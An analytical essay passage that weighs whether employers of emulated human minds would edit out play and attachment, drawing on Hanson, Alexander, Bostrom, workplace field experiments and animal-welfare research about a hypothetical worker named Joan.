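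Selection could also reduce play without any editing. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people, so if those people seldom played, the economy would have little play. But he expects them to be more often married, extraverted and agreeable than people now, because he thinks such people are more productive. He also expects the longest-lasting human traits to be those that support social interaction, embody shared standards, or exist in most mammals, and play and attachment fit that description well.

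In his one passage about removing love, in *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson writes that tweaks might greatly reduce the desire for sex and pair bonding without reducing output, and that many of the most productive emulations might accept them. He thinks this unlikely in the early years because pair bonding is deeply embedded in human nature. He notes that castrated men in the past often wanted to marry, and that many had active sex lives. But he assumes that emulations keep modestly strong desires for sex and love partly because a world without them would be harder to analyse, so the assumption is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

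### Alexander's ten minutes

In *Book Review*, his 2016 essay on Hanson's book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage on pair bonding and finds it far too cautious. He says he could already suppress the desires the passage describes with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil. He expects firms to suppress them in emulations "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em". He argues that emulation would allow precise targeting and mass trials, and that emulations would have no body for a drug to harm.

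Alexander's example is better evidence about sex than about love. A drug that lowers sexual desire need not weaken a bond, as the case of the castrated men who wanted to marry suggests. Joan's bond with her sister does not depend on sex. Prairie voles without oxytocin receptors still paired up, which also suggests that attachment is harder to remove than the effect of a single drug implies. At a thousand times human speed, ten minutes of clock time is about a week of experience, so the first firms to make the edit would know almost nothing about its slow effects.

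Alexander adds two edits that would threaten play more directly. One is a permanent, precisely placed stimulant to keep workers' minds from wandering. Stimulants suppress play in young rats, so an editor who only wanted Joan to concentrate might remove her jokes as a side effect. The other would give her boss control of her brain's reward centres, so the boss could make checking contracts feel better than anything else she might do. She would still be able to play and love, but would have no reason to.

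Alexander places the emulation economy partway along a path to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. At the end of that path, companies run by algorithms trade only with each other, and the economy keeps growing although nobody benefits. He sees almost no interesting difference between that world and one in which firms make full use of these edits.

### Hanson's reply

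Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replies that Alexander underrates how useful human behaviour is. Evolution kept our habits because they helped our ancestors compete, so an employer would do better to repair and repurpose them than to discard them. Workers who take breaks get more done, apparently for reasons that have little to do with motivation. A wandering mind sometimes finds an unnoticed problem or opportunity. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help to form and maintain.

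The usefulness of breaks is an argument for rest, and Joan can rest without playing. Mind-wandering is a better argument, because a Joan who thought only about the clause in front of her might miss a fraud spread across several contracts. The point about relationships rests on a confusion between the worker's interests and the firm's. If Joan's charm wins her a promotion that would otherwise have gone to a colleague, she gains and the firm may not. An editor who cared about the total output of all the workers would value her friendships only where they helped people work together, and might want to remove the rest.

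A reader's comment under Hanson's post points out that a company could copy a single successfully edited worker until she and her copies dominated an industry. Unedited workers could therefore lose their jobs even if most attempts at pruning failed. Hanson's argument gives good reasons to expect most crude edits to fail, but it would have to hold for nearly all of them to protect Joan.

Part of the disagreement arises because he makes no promise about the long term. His claim that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive covers the early part of his era. The era might last only a year or two by the clock, though that would feel like millennia to a typical worker. Bostrom warns that the long run might arrive quickly among minds that can copy themselves. Joan's descendants could joke with each other for several subjective centuries and still lose the ability within a calendar year.

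### Animals that play near subsistence

In the Overcoming Bias post *Play Will Persist*, Hanson responds to the wider fear that low wages would end play. He notes that foragers and farmers lived near subsistence and still played a great deal, as do many animals. Young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15% of their daily calories on play, and it can leave them exposed to predators. The biologist Harcourt watched southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26. Of those killed, 22 had been playing in shallow pools just before the attack. Hanson argues that because play takes so much energy and carries such risk, it must bring large gains.

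The seal figures do not show how much danger play added, because if most pups in the pools were playing anyway, most victims would have been playing too.

The larger problem is that an animal living near subsistence may still have plenty of spare time. A commenter on the post gives the example of a tiger, which gains little by hunting on a full stomach because it cannot store the meat and would use up the prey in its territory. It therefore loses almost nothing by resting. But Joan could sell an extra hour of contract checking at close to her usual wage, at least until she got tired, so an hour with the fiddle costs her an hour's pay.

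Spare time explains how animals are able to play, but not why they use the calories or accept the danger, so Hanson's inference that play is useful to them still stands. But he cannot infer that play would be worth the time it takes from a worker whose every hour has a price. The scientific review he quotes also complicates his case. It lists "adequate to abundant food resources" among the traits that playing species often share, and it reports that many groups of animals reduced or lost play after evolving it, so competition has evidently removed play before.

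Human farmers are a closer comparison to Joan, because they could often raise more food by working longer. Many still had feast days and days of rest. The same commenter points out that religion protected some of this leisure, and another asks why so many religions would create leisure if it served no purpose. Perhaps a shared day of rest benefits everybody who keeps it, although any one farmer could get ahead by working through it. If so, the leisure survived because a rule limited competition.

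### Would the old functions matter at work?

Hanson mentions several functions of play in animals and people. Each might also apply in an office, but an employer who could copy and inspect minds could get some of the same results in other ways.

| What play does | How it looks in Joan | What an employer might use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Practises skills and discovers new ones | She invents absurd contracts with a trainee | Let one Joan play while she trains, then copy her |
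| Shows loyalty and builds trust | Her teasing never turns cruel | Records of how her copies have behaved |
| Settles status | She usually wins the banter | Ranks and track records |
| Says awkward things indirectly | She jokes about a colleague's late paperwork | Nothing obvious |

Learning is the weakest reason to keep play, because a firm needs to teach a skill only once. Workers copied from a few trainees could rely on the play those trainees had done, as long as the work did not change much afterwards.

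It is harder to judge whether emulated workers would still need play to build trust. Hanson's scenario includes minds that let teammates read their surface thoughts, and simulations that secretly test a worker's loyalty. These resemble the direct inspection that Bostrom thought would make displays unnecessary. They might not replace play completely, since reading a colleague's thoughts now does not show how that colleague will behave under pressure in six months. Indirect speech looks most likely to survive, because people who work together will still have things to say that are better said as a joke.

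Trust and tact are very useful in a team that stays together for subjective decades, but a copy that lives for an hour to check one contract has little use for them. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work.

### Competition as the source of love

In a talk on societies of artificial minds, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) makes a broader version of Hanson's case. He is answering *Meditations on Moloch*, in which Alexander feared that relentless competition would destroy every value that did not help its holder win. Beren points out that affection, play and curiosity themselves came out of relentless competition, because friends survive dangers that would kill a loner and play pushes a learner to explore. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) calls Hanson perhaps one of the earliest thinkers about a world of copied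 minds, but thinks artificial minds are more likely than emulations.

Bostrom's point about biased samples weakens this argument. Creatures who ask whether competition can produce love must already live somewhere that it did, so their existence is weak evidence of how often it happens. This is less of a problem for play, which evolved independently in several groups of animals, including fish and turtles, because most of those lineages never produced creatures that could ask the question.

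More usefully, Beren lists conditions under which competition favours such values. The competitors must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from dealing with each other, and be able to deter cheats. They must also communicate well and remember how others behaved. Finally, they must be unable to calculate the best move every time, so that they rely on habits such as honesty. He thinks perfect monitoring could make many human values unnecessary, and minds able to merge would change the rules altogether.

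Several of these conditions would fail in Joan's office if the firm owned her template. The firm could alter her, but she could not alter it. Two short-lived copies might deal with each other once and then end. The conditions hold better between clans, Hanson's word for all the copies of one original person, because a clan lasts a long time, has a reputation to protect and is legally responsible for what its members do. If Joan's clan owned her template, it would decide on edits and would have more reason than an employer to care how she felt. But it would also compete for work against clans that had accepted the edit.

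Beren gives another reason to doubt that a single pruned type would take over. In nature, when a species becomes very common, other species face more selection pressure to evolve ways of countering it, which tends to preserve variety. Similarly, if nearly all workers were humourless, a firm with a few playful ones might win the clients who preferred them. This might keep some playful workers employed, though it would not keep play common.

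### Two ways to lose, and what could prevent them

Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and interests of their own "eudaemonic", from a Greek word for flourishing, and describes two ways they might be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

Hanson's growth figures suggest how fast playful workers could become a tiny minority. He expects the emulation economy to double roughly every month, mainly by adding workers. If playful and pruned workers started out equal in number, and only the pruned ones doubled every month, fewer than one worker in a thousand would be playful after ten months. This could happen without any playful worker dying or losing anything. Bostrom would still call it a disaster, because the pruned minds would have taken resources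 that others could have used for better lives.

Something similar could happen without pruning. Alexander imagines a main copy who takes a holiday every day while a thousand copies of her do the work. Every copy can still play and remembers a life of constant leisure, but only about one in a thousand is enjoying any at a given moment.

Bostrom concludes that trying to prevent work-only minds from appearing would fail. Careful checking could stop copying errors, but a mind can also change by learning or by adding new abilities. Some people would already give up leisure to multiply, and he sees no way to exclude them that is both practical and ethical.

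He prefers to change what competition rewards, for example by having a government tax work-only minds and subsidise the others. He thinks this would be cheaper than a ban, because firms could still use work-only minds where they were most valuable. The subsidy would be hard to target, though. A firm could claim it for a Joan who was able to play but never give her an evening off, so the government would have to pay for hours of play and check that they took place.

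Bostrom gives several reasons why play might not survive even if the people who value it could pay for it themselves. Richer work-only minds might steal from playful ones or bend the law in their own favour. Playful people might gradually change their preferences or have descendants who did not share them. And many people might want playful minds to exist in the distant future, but each might leave the others to pay for them.

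A tax in one country would not solve the problem for long, because rivals without the tax would grow faster. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the flood of copies that drives wages down, but he thinks it would need intensive surveillance, which he considers hard to manage.

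That surveillance is also the main danger. To check whether Joan could still joke, an authority would have to look inside her mind, and it could use the same access to punish her for what she joked about. Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He says that whether to work towards one now is a separate question from whether it is the only solution.

In a footnote he suggests a much smaller safeguard, which he calls a safety pact. Before accepting an edit, Joan could make a copy of herself and give it the authority to reverse the change within a set period. The copy would judge whether the edited Joan had lost something she cared about. This would protect her from an edit she came to regret, provided that she, not the firm, controlled her file. She could still lose her job to another clan that accepted the edit and kept it.

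## What an employer would gain and lose by the edit

An employer would prune Joan to get more working hours out of her for the same rent. Whether that pays depends on how the edit affects her work in the hours she would have worked anyway. Simple algebra shows how much worse that work could get before the employer lost money.

### The break-even rule

Suppose Joan is awake for T hours a day and spends h of them on play and company. She works the remaining T − h hours and checks q contracts an hour, which makes q(T − h) a day. After the edit she works all T hours, but her output per hour falls by a fraction d, so she checks q(1 − d)T. Her hardware costs the same either way. The edit therefore pays if

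q(1 − d)T > q(T − h), which simplifies to d < h/T.

The employer gains only if the worker's output per hour falls by less than the share of her waking day she used to spend on play and company.

As an illustration, suppose Joan is awake for 16 hours, spends two of them on the fiddle, jokes and calls to Alice, and checks eight contracts an hour while working. She checks 112 contracts in her 14 working hours. The edited Joan would work all 16 hours, so she could slow to seven contracts an hour, a fall of 12.5%, and still check 112. If the edit didn't slow her at all, she would check 128, a gain of about 14%, which is the most the employer could hope for.

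The rule assumes that the two extra hours are as productive as the others. Hanson's figures on fatigue, which Alexander quotes, give a reason to doubt this. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so a worker needs roughly one minute of rest for every ten of work. If Joan's jokes and calls also serve as her breaks, the edited Joan will still need almost an hour and a half of rest in a 16-hour day. The edit then frees only about half an hour, and it raises her daily output only if her hourly output falls by less than 4%. This estimate assumes that an hour of teasing rests her as well as an hour of doing nothing, which the fatigue figures don't show.

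"Output" in the rule also has to mean the whole firm's output. If the edited Joan checks ten more contracts and her bored colleagues check twelve fewer between them, the firm checks two fewer contracts overall.

### Sharing one evening among a thousand workers

A firm that copies its workers can save those hours more cheaply by copying a rested worker many times. Suppose a template spends r hours on rest and company, and the firm then makes N copies that each work for w hours and end. The firm pays for r + Nw hours of experience, of which r produce nothing, so the overhead is r/(r + Nw), which falls as N grows.

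The break-even rule changes too. If the edit removes h of the template's r hours, the firm saves those hours once, but any loss of hourly output affects every copy. The edit is then worthwhile only if d < h/(r + Nw). The table assumes that the template spends eight hours on rest and company, that each copy works for 12 hours, and that the edit would remove two of the eight hours.

| Copies made from each template | Share of paid hours spent on rest and company | Largest fall in hourly output at which the edit still pays |
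|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.017% |

With a thousand copies of Joan, the edit would lose money if it reduced each copy's output by more than about seven seconds of work per 12-hour shift. Where short-lived copies can do the job, meeting Joan's needs is almost free, so the edit would save the employer almost nothing.

Alexander suggests that if a surgeon's operations do not carry over from one day to the next, she could sleep for one night and the firm could start every later shift from the copy that had just woken up. The firm could reuse a single holiday in the same way. He also suggests speeding a worker up a thousandfold for a week's holiday, so that she is back at her desk ten minutes later. That would help with a deadline, but it would not save rent, because hardware costs rise with speed.

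A copy that starts the day content may still grow lonely before the end of a long shift. The firm can also avoid that cheaply, by running more copies for less time each. The overhead depends on the total hours the copies work, so 12,000 copies that each last an hour cost no more than 1,000 that each last 12 hours, apart from the cost of copying. Hanson expects many of these tasks to take about an hour.

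### Jobs that need yesterday's memories

When a short-lived copy ends, the firm loses everything she learned. That hardly matters if each contract stands alone, but it matters a great deal if Joan is six weeks into a dispute with a shipping agent and has worked out which of his threats are bluffs. To use that knowledge, the firm must keep the same Joan running from one day to the next and give her a fresh rest each day, so N falls to one and the overhead returns to 40%.

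Notes could pass on some of what she knows, but they are a poor substitute for a relationship. In *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2011) studied the later effects of early contact between people by randomly assigning groups of microfinance borrowers to meet either weekly or monthly while repaying their first loan. Borrowers from the monthly groups were about three and a half times as likely to default on their next loan, although by then all the groups met equally often. In a follow-up with the same title, Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013) report that borrowers who had met weekly still saw more of each other nearly two years later and were more willing to share risks.

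Those borrowers were neighbours, not employees, and frequent meetings might also have taught them to repay on time. But the benefit arrived late and depended on people remembering each other. If the firm reset Joan every morning, she would not remember the shipping agent, though he would remember all their conversations.

Employers would therefore be most tempted to make the edit in jobs that need a continuous memory, and those jobs often require people to get on with each other.

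### What an adult scan already contains

Hanson expects that scanning will at first destroy the brain, and that the first people scanned will be at the peak of their careers. A worker like Joan would therefore keep whatever she had gained from her childhood games and her early bond with Alice. An employer who edited her would lose only what play and attachment still do for her as an adult.

This argument is sound for Joan, but it assumes that the benefits survive the edit. Removing her ability to tease might also damage the skill at reading people that she gained from teasing. The argument is weaker for younger people, because a teenager's brain has had less of the benefit, and Hanson expects later scans to be of young people, who learn better.

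The case for the edit fails completely for a mind raised from infancy as an emulation. Removing play and social attachment from an infant would repeat the deprivation experiments on a person, and every copy would inherit the result. Hanson expects emulated children to be rare, and often famous among the many copies who remember being them.

A firm would save little money by spoiling such a childhood. Suppose one child grows up over 20 subjective years, and the firm then makes a thousand copies that each work for 30. The childhood is about 0.07% of the hours the firm pays for, by the overhead formula. Even an employer who cared only about cost could let the child play and love her family, and consider an edit only after she had grown up.

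### Working beside friends

Economists have compared the same worker on days with and without friends nearby, though no employer has removed a worker's capacity for friendship. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul made this comparison on a large British fruit farm during the 2004 season (*Social Incentives in the Workplace*, 2009). Each picker had her own row and was paid by the kilogram, so her pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Workers were asked to name up to seven friends on the farm. A manager moved people between fields daily as fruit ripened and orders came in, and the economists' checks suggested that he took no account of friendships. The average picker had a friend in the field on 62% of her days there.

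On average, having friends in the field made no difference to how much a worker picked, but the effect depended on the friends' ability. A picker was about 10% more productive when at least one friend in the field was more able than she was, and about 10% less productive when she was the most able of her friends there. The evidence suggests that friends adjusted their speed to stay close enough to talk. For the farm as a whole, the gains slightly outweighed the losses, and keeping friends together all the time would have raised productivity by only 2.6%.

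An edit that ended friendship on such a farm would cost the owner a little. In a team of only Joans, it might change nothing, because copies of one person start with the same ability and so have no faster or slower friend to match.

In *Socializing at Work*, Park (2019) found a clearer loss from friendship. He studied 104 women who filleted fish at a plant in Vietnam for a fixed daily wage plus a piece rate. They had chosen where to stand before the experiment, but for five months he had the firm assign their places at random each day, so chance decided who worked beside a friend.

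A worker with a friend directly beside her filleted about 6% less fish per hour. A friend across the table or diagonally opposite had no effect. Everybody wore a face mask, which made it hard to talk to anyone except an immediate neighbour, but workers could still easily see the others. Chatting therefore explains the drop better than rivalry or shame.

The drop cost a worker about 4% of her hourly wage, or roughly a day's pay a month. Most seemed to think working beside friends was worth the money. From workers' choices of place, Park estimated that 87% valued working beside friends and that the median worker would give up 4.5% of her wage for it. Joan's employer could not profit much from a similar taste, because her wage is already close to the cost of her hardware and has little room to fall.

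The plant got its extra fish by changing where people stood, so these results are a weak argument for pruning Joan. An employer could do the same in a virtual office by changing the seating plan, and Joan could still see her friends after work. Working beside a friend reduced output by 9% among workers who scored low on conscientiousness, but by only 2% among those who scored high. Hanson expects the most copied emulations to be unusually conscientious, so the edit would recover less output from them than from an average worker.

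Friendship can also lower output when working fast reduces friends' pay. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, compared piece rates with a relative scheme that paid workers according to how their output compared with the group's average, so anyone who worked fast reduced everyone else's pay. Under the relative scheme, workers held back, especially when working with close friends. Output per worker was at least 50% higher under piece rates.

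Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, found that managers on fixed wages favoured workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability, and that this hurt the firm's overall performance. When the firm paid managers performance bonuses, they focused on the most able workers instead.

In both studies the employer could deal with the problem by changing how people were paid. Piece rates also brought an improvement of at least 50%, much larger than the 14% that a harmless edit would bring in the example above, although friends were only part of the reason workers held back.

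### Loneliness and teamwork

The fruit picking and fish filleting studies show how friends affect work that people do alone and that can be measured by weight. Park cites a study of all kinds of jobs in a local labour market, which found peer effects only in routine work, so these results may be weak evidence about jobs in which people depend on each other.

Ozcelik and Barsade (2018), in *No Employee an Island*, looked at a wider range of work. They surveyed 672 employees of an American city government and a private company, including clerks, truck drivers, engineers and police officers. Employees rated how lonely they felt at work. Six weeks later, 114 supervisors rated the employees' performance, and colleagues rated how approachable each employee was.

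Lonelier employees received lower performance ratings. Loneliness was linked to these ratings through colleagues finding the employees less approachable and through the employees feeling less committed to the organisation. The link between loneliness and ratings remained after the researchers took account of personality, general mood and loneliness outside work. The study can't show that loneliness caused the poorer performance, since colleagues might avoid people who do bad work, leaving them lonely.

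A Joan who did not need company could not be lonely, so an editor could read this study as a case for removing that need. But she might still get poor ratings, because the study links loneliness to ratings through approachability and commitment. It measured approachability partly by asking whether a colleague was likeable and whether others could easily bring her their problems, and commitment with statements such as one about how much the organisation meant to the employee personally. A Joan without attachments might score badly on both while feeling content.

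*The Value of Bonding at Work* (Belot and Hakimov, 2025) comes closer to testing what friendship does for a team. It reports an experiment at a lender in Kyrgyzstan with about 100 small offices. Half of the offices, chosen at random, received money for six social activities over three months, which staff picked from a list of ten that included picnics, film nights and a pantomime game. Many of the activities were play in the ordinary sense, so this is one of the few workplace experiments that bear on both of Joan's capacities.

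Belot and Hakimov (2026), in a revision of *The Value of Bonding at Work*, report that perceived collegiality and workplace friendships rose by 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. Individual productivity did not change. But the offices that had held the activities did better in the firm's inter-office competition in the final month, and in the following months the share of staff who left fell by 4 to 4.5 percentage points, from between 9% and 13%. The 2025 version found that the effect on leaving had faded six months after the activities ended.

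The explanation is less certain than the result. In the 2025 version, the researchers thought staff were mainly returning the company's generosity, since loan officers in the chosen offices became more willing to do unpaid extra work. The revision gives more weight to friends being less inclined to leave shared tasks to each other and to staff liking their jobs more. Either way, a pruned Joan would respond less, because a picnic would mean little to her.

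This benefit would be somewhat smaller in an emulation economy. When a worker leaves, a firm that can restart her from a saved file loses only what she learned after the save, so retention would matter most in jobs where short-lived copies cannot help.

### Teaching and invention

Teaching seems to need conversation more than friendship. In an experiment that Jason Sandvik and colleagues published in 2020, a sales firm paired its staff at random and encouraged them to ask each other for advice in structured meetings. Their sales rose by more than 20% on average, and the gains lasted for at least 20 weeks. An edited Joan might do quite well in such meetings, as long as colleagues still felt able to ask her questions.

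The evidence on invention is thin and mostly concerns mood. In a 1987 experiment, Alice Isen and colleagues gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it would burn without dripping on the floor. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. People who had just watched a few minutes of comedy solved the problem much more often than people who had watched a neutral film.

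A cheerful mood might therefore help Joan draft an unusual clause. She would not necessarily have to play, because an editor able to adjust her mood directly could make her cheerful without jokes. Play could still help her invent in ways that a good mood does not, for example by leading her to try an absurd idea that turns out to work. Tests lasting a few minutes would not detect that, and nobody seems to have compared how inventive employees are over years with and without play.

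### Which jobs would suit the edit

The jobs below are all ones that Joan's firm might give her. The last column combines the template arithmetic with the workplace evidence.

| Job | What play and attachment probably add | Can short-lived copies do it? | Would the edit pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking standard contracts alone | Very little | Yes | Hardly, because rested copies already make company almost free |
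| Looking after an old archive alone for years | Very little | No | Probably, if it does little other harm |
| Handling one shipping agent's disputes for years | Trust, tact and a shared history | No | Doubtful |
| Training new contract checkers | Being easy to approach | Mostly, since the firm can copy the finished trainee | Hardly |
| Drafting new kinds of contract | A good mood, perhaps odd ideas | For some tasks | Unclear |

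The case for the edit is strongest in the archive. Joan needs years to learn the archive's quirks, so the firm cannot reset her each morning, but she seldom has to deal with other people. The market for such workers might be small, because Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, and many of the remaining jobs involve managing or negotiating.

An employer with a mixed workforce could edit only the archive keepers. That would limit the damage from a bad edit, but the archive keepers might find it hard to move to other jobs later.

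### How to test the edit fairly

Testing the edit by pruning one copy of Joan, putting her in an empty office and counting the contracts she checks in a day would exaggerate the benefit for several reasons.

A one-day test would show the full gain from the extra hours but few of the losses that build up slowly. Suppose the edited Joan's hourly output fell by one percentage point every month, a made-up figure, as she lost touch with clients and became worse at judging people. The test would show a gain of about 14%. By the end of the 13th month she would be doing less each day than an unedited Joan, and after 25 months the later losses would have cancelled out the early gains. Over three years the employer would be about 6% worse off.

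A researcher also can't see what happens to other people in an empty office. In the Kyrgyz experiment, the picnics improved the results of whole offices and more people stayed, but a researcher who had looked only at individual output would have found no benefit.

The choice of comparison can mislead as well. If the unedited Joan also sits alone in an empty office, she is lonely and the edited one is not, so the edit looks better than it would beside a Joan who had her usual company. The employer needs at least three alternatives to the pruned Joan:

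- an unedited Joan with her normal play and company
- an unedited Joan who works the same long hours as the pruned one, to separate the effect of the hours from the effect of the edit
- short-lived copies from a rested template, wherever the job allows them, because the edit has to beat the cheapest alternative

The firm should then test whole teams, because an edited Joan might check contracts as fast as ever and still make every team she joined slightly worse. It should assign the edit to teams at random, and also move edited and unedited Joans between teams. The economists Ben Weidmann and David Deming used a similar method to identify good team players. They put the same people into several randomly chosen groups and looked for those whose groups kept doing better than the members' individual skills predicted. People who were good at reading emotions in photographs of eyes tended to improve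 their groups in this way.

The trial should include trainees, angry clients and a few emergencies, because a quiet week of standard contracts would not test the abilities most at risk. The clients should not know which Joan they are dealing with. The trial should also last about as long as the job, because in the microfinance experiment the difference in defaults appeared on the next loan, after the difference in meetings had ended.

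Running the trial at high speed would shorten the wait, but a client who lives at human speed cannot build three years of trust in a day. The firm would have to emulate the clients too or wait the full three years.

For jobs that short-lived copies can do, it would be hard to justify the edit even with a well-designed trial. With a thousand copies per template, the edit could save the employer at most two hours of a template's time for every thousand shifts, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced hourly output by less than 0.017%. If Joan's daily output varies by about 5% from day to day, detecting a loss that small would take roughly 1.4 million days of work from edited copies and as many from unedited ones.

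## What the loss would mean for the edited mind's wellbeing

An employer who expected no profit from editing Joan could still defend the edit as a kindness, since it would spare her the pain of missing her sister. That defence is stronger for some edits than for others. The table lists the probable effects of each of the four changes on a Joan who lives long enough to feel them. Nobody has made any of these edits, so the entries are inferences from research on animals and people.

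| What the employer did | Distress | Pleasure from play and company | Relationships | Awareness of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied the opportunity | High, and it grows with time | None until the ban ends, then as much as before | Joan still loves Alice, but Alice hears nothing | She knows exactly what she is missing |
| Dulled the reward | Moderate, because she keeps trying and finds it disappointing | Little | Calls to Alice get shorter and flatter | She remembers enjoying them |
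| Removed the need | Low | Some, when somebody else starts it | They last as long as other people make the effort | She knows that she has changed but does not mind |
| Removed the ability | Low if the need went too, high if it stayed | None | She remembers old friends but feels nothing special for them, and makes no new ones | She remembers what she did, but perhaps not why it mattered |

### Which change would hurt most

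Joan's distress depends mainly on whether she still needs closeness. If the employer blocks her calls, she gets lonelier as the day goes on, as volunteers in the isolation experiments did, but the ban can end. She would suffer most if an editor removed her ability to feel close to anyone but left her craving closeness. She could then spend a whole evening with Alice and feel no better. An editor could easily make this mistake, just as poultry breeders removed brooding from most hens but left the search for a nest.

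*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of fur farming, defines the harm of being unable to play as the frustration an animal feels when it is motivated to play but can't. On this definition, a cage too small for play does not cause this harm to a mink that has no wish to play. Removing Joan's need to play would likewise end the only harm that the definition covers.

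The edit would also end a good deal of pleasure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Joan gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of checking contracts and five from an hour with her fiddle or with Alice. If she works 14 hours and spends two on play and company, she gets 24 units a day. If her employer fills those two hours with contracts, and her longing takes two units off every hour, her total falls to 16 × (1 − 2) = −16. If an editor then removes the longing, her total rises to 16, which is still less than the original 24.

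She suffers far less with the edit than under the ban, but she has a third less enjoyment than in her old life. An employer who bans calls and then offers the edit as a cure is relieving suffering that the employer caused.

### Play as a sign of good welfare

Animal welfare scientists pay attention to play because animals in trouble usually stop playing. *Animal play and animal welfare* (Held and Špinka, 2011) reviews many examples. During a 22-day food shortage on a Caribbean island, play among free-living rhesus monkeys fell 17-fold. Deer fawns that got a third less milk played about a third less. Wild meerkats that received extra food played more than twice as often as others. Lambs castrated at a week old played less for at least three days.

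Animals also seem to enjoy play. In a 1963 experiment, young chimpanzees pressed levers to get food, petting or play. They worked as hard for play as for fresh fruit, their favourite food, and harder for play than for petting. This experiment and the rats that press a lever to reach a playmate are fairly strong evidence that an animal without play misses something it values.

The amount of play is still an unreliable measure of how well an animal is doing. Kittens play more when their mother reduces her care, perhaps because they will soon have to manage alone. Calves released from confinement gallop and buck more than calves that were never confined. Captive bonobos play more just before feeding, when the group is tense. *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play* adds that social play can relate to conflict and attachment as well as pleasure. A burst of joking in Joan's office could therefore mean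 that the team was happy, or that it had just had a dreadful week.

Play is also more useful for detecting bad lives than for telling good ones apart. Few researchers have studied play in animals that were already doing very well, so it is unclear whether frequent play distinguishes an excellent life from one merely free of trouble. Held and Špinka suggest that in species whose adults rarely play, an adult that does not play may still be doing well. When such an adult does play, as when a sheep leaps after shearing, it is probably feeling good.

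Humans keep playing as adults, and Joan has played most evenings. If she stopped without any edit, her friends would have reason to worry, because people often lose interest in play when they are depressed. After the edit, they could no longer infer anything from her not playing, so if she later became ill or overworked, they would be missing one of the easiest signs to notice.

Play may improve an animal's welfare as well as indicate it. St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025), in *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, argue that play makes animals more flexible, and that flexible animals recover better from stress. In one experiment they describe, an hour of play a day partly restored the flexibility that rats lose when they grow up in isolation, but did not restore the inhibitory signals in the prefrontal cortex that isolation had reduced. Human adults who rate themselves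 as playful also rate themselves as better at adapting to difficult situations, but both ratings come from the same person.

St John Wallis and colleagues call this support preliminary. They also point out that flexibility may not help much in a barren, unchanging place, where there is nothing to adapt to. A pruned Joan who checked the same kind of contract every day might therefore lose little resilience that she needed, though she would still lose the pleasure.

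### People who want little company

A few people want little company without any edit. Psychologists call this trait social anhedonia, a lack of interest in other people and of pleasure in being with them. Brown, Silvia and colleagues (2007), in *When the Need to Belong Goes Wrong*, gave 245 American students handheld computers that prompted them eight times a day for a week to record how they felt, whether they were with anyone and whether they would rather be alone.

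The team compared social anhedonia with social anxiety, in which a person wants company but fears humiliation or rejection. Students high in either trait felt less positive than others. Those high in social anhedonia also spent more time alone but reported no more negative feeling, while those high in social anxiety were sadder, more anxious and more self-conscious.

Social anxiety was linked to sadness only among students low in social anhedonia, meaning those who enjoy company. Being unable to get company seems to make people sad only if they want it. This fits the table's distinction between an unmet need, which causes distress, and a missing need, which reduces pleasure.

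Unlike Joan, the students had not lost the need suddenly as adults, and the study cannot show that their lack of interest in company caused their lower mood. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which 24% of socially anhedonic people developed illnesses related to schizophrenia within ten years, compared with 1% of a control group. Some of the students' missing pleasure may therefore come from a developing illness, which an edit need not reproduce.

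Psychologists also disagree about whether socially anhedonic people suffer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Some People Get Little Pleasure From Social Interaction*, they tend to have more negative feelings, less support from others and poorer coping skills. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the questionnaire. Brown's team kept only 15 of the usual 40 questions, because some of the others seemed to measure trouble controlling emotions. The shorter version had a much weaker correlation with social anxiety (0.12 instead of 0.30), so studies that use the full version may count some anxious people as socially anhedonic.

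Studies also disagree about whether socially anhedonic people benefit from the company they do not seek. In Brown's study, students generally felt better with others than alone, and this was no less true of the socially anhedonic ones. *The social world of the socially anhedonic*, another week-long study by Kwapil, Silvia and colleagues, found that people high in the trait felt better alone. They were also alone by choice, not because they felt excluded.

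Kasanova, Oorschot and Myin-Germeys, in *Social anhedonia and asociality in psychosis revisited*, found that people with psychosis enjoyed company as much as healthy people did, though psychiatrists often describe them as indifferent to it. How much time they spent with others depended partly on their lack of drive. They resemble Joan after an editor has removed her need for company. She is pleased when Alice rings but never thinks of ringing her. If the comparison holds, a colleague might restore much of the pleasure she lost by booking regular calls between her and Alice.

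This doesn't apply to everyone who likes being alone. Introverts often still need to belong, as Brown's team notes, and may want a few close friends and a quiet house. In 2019 Virginia Thomas and Margarita Azmitia reported that young people who spent time alone because they enjoyed it were not especially lonely or depressed, while those who did so because they felt uncomfortable with others tended to be. A contented walker who spends every weekend alone on the hills would be weak evidence for an employer's claim that an edited Joan would be just as happy, because the walker still enjoys her walks and may have an old friend to tell about them on Monday.

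### Could Joan be worse off without minding?

Suppose the editor also made Joan enjoy contracts more, raising each hour of work from 1 unit of enjoyment to 1.5. Over 16 hours she would get 24 units, the same as before any edit. If enjoyment is all that matters to how well a life goes, she has lost nothing, but many philosophers think she has lost a great deal.

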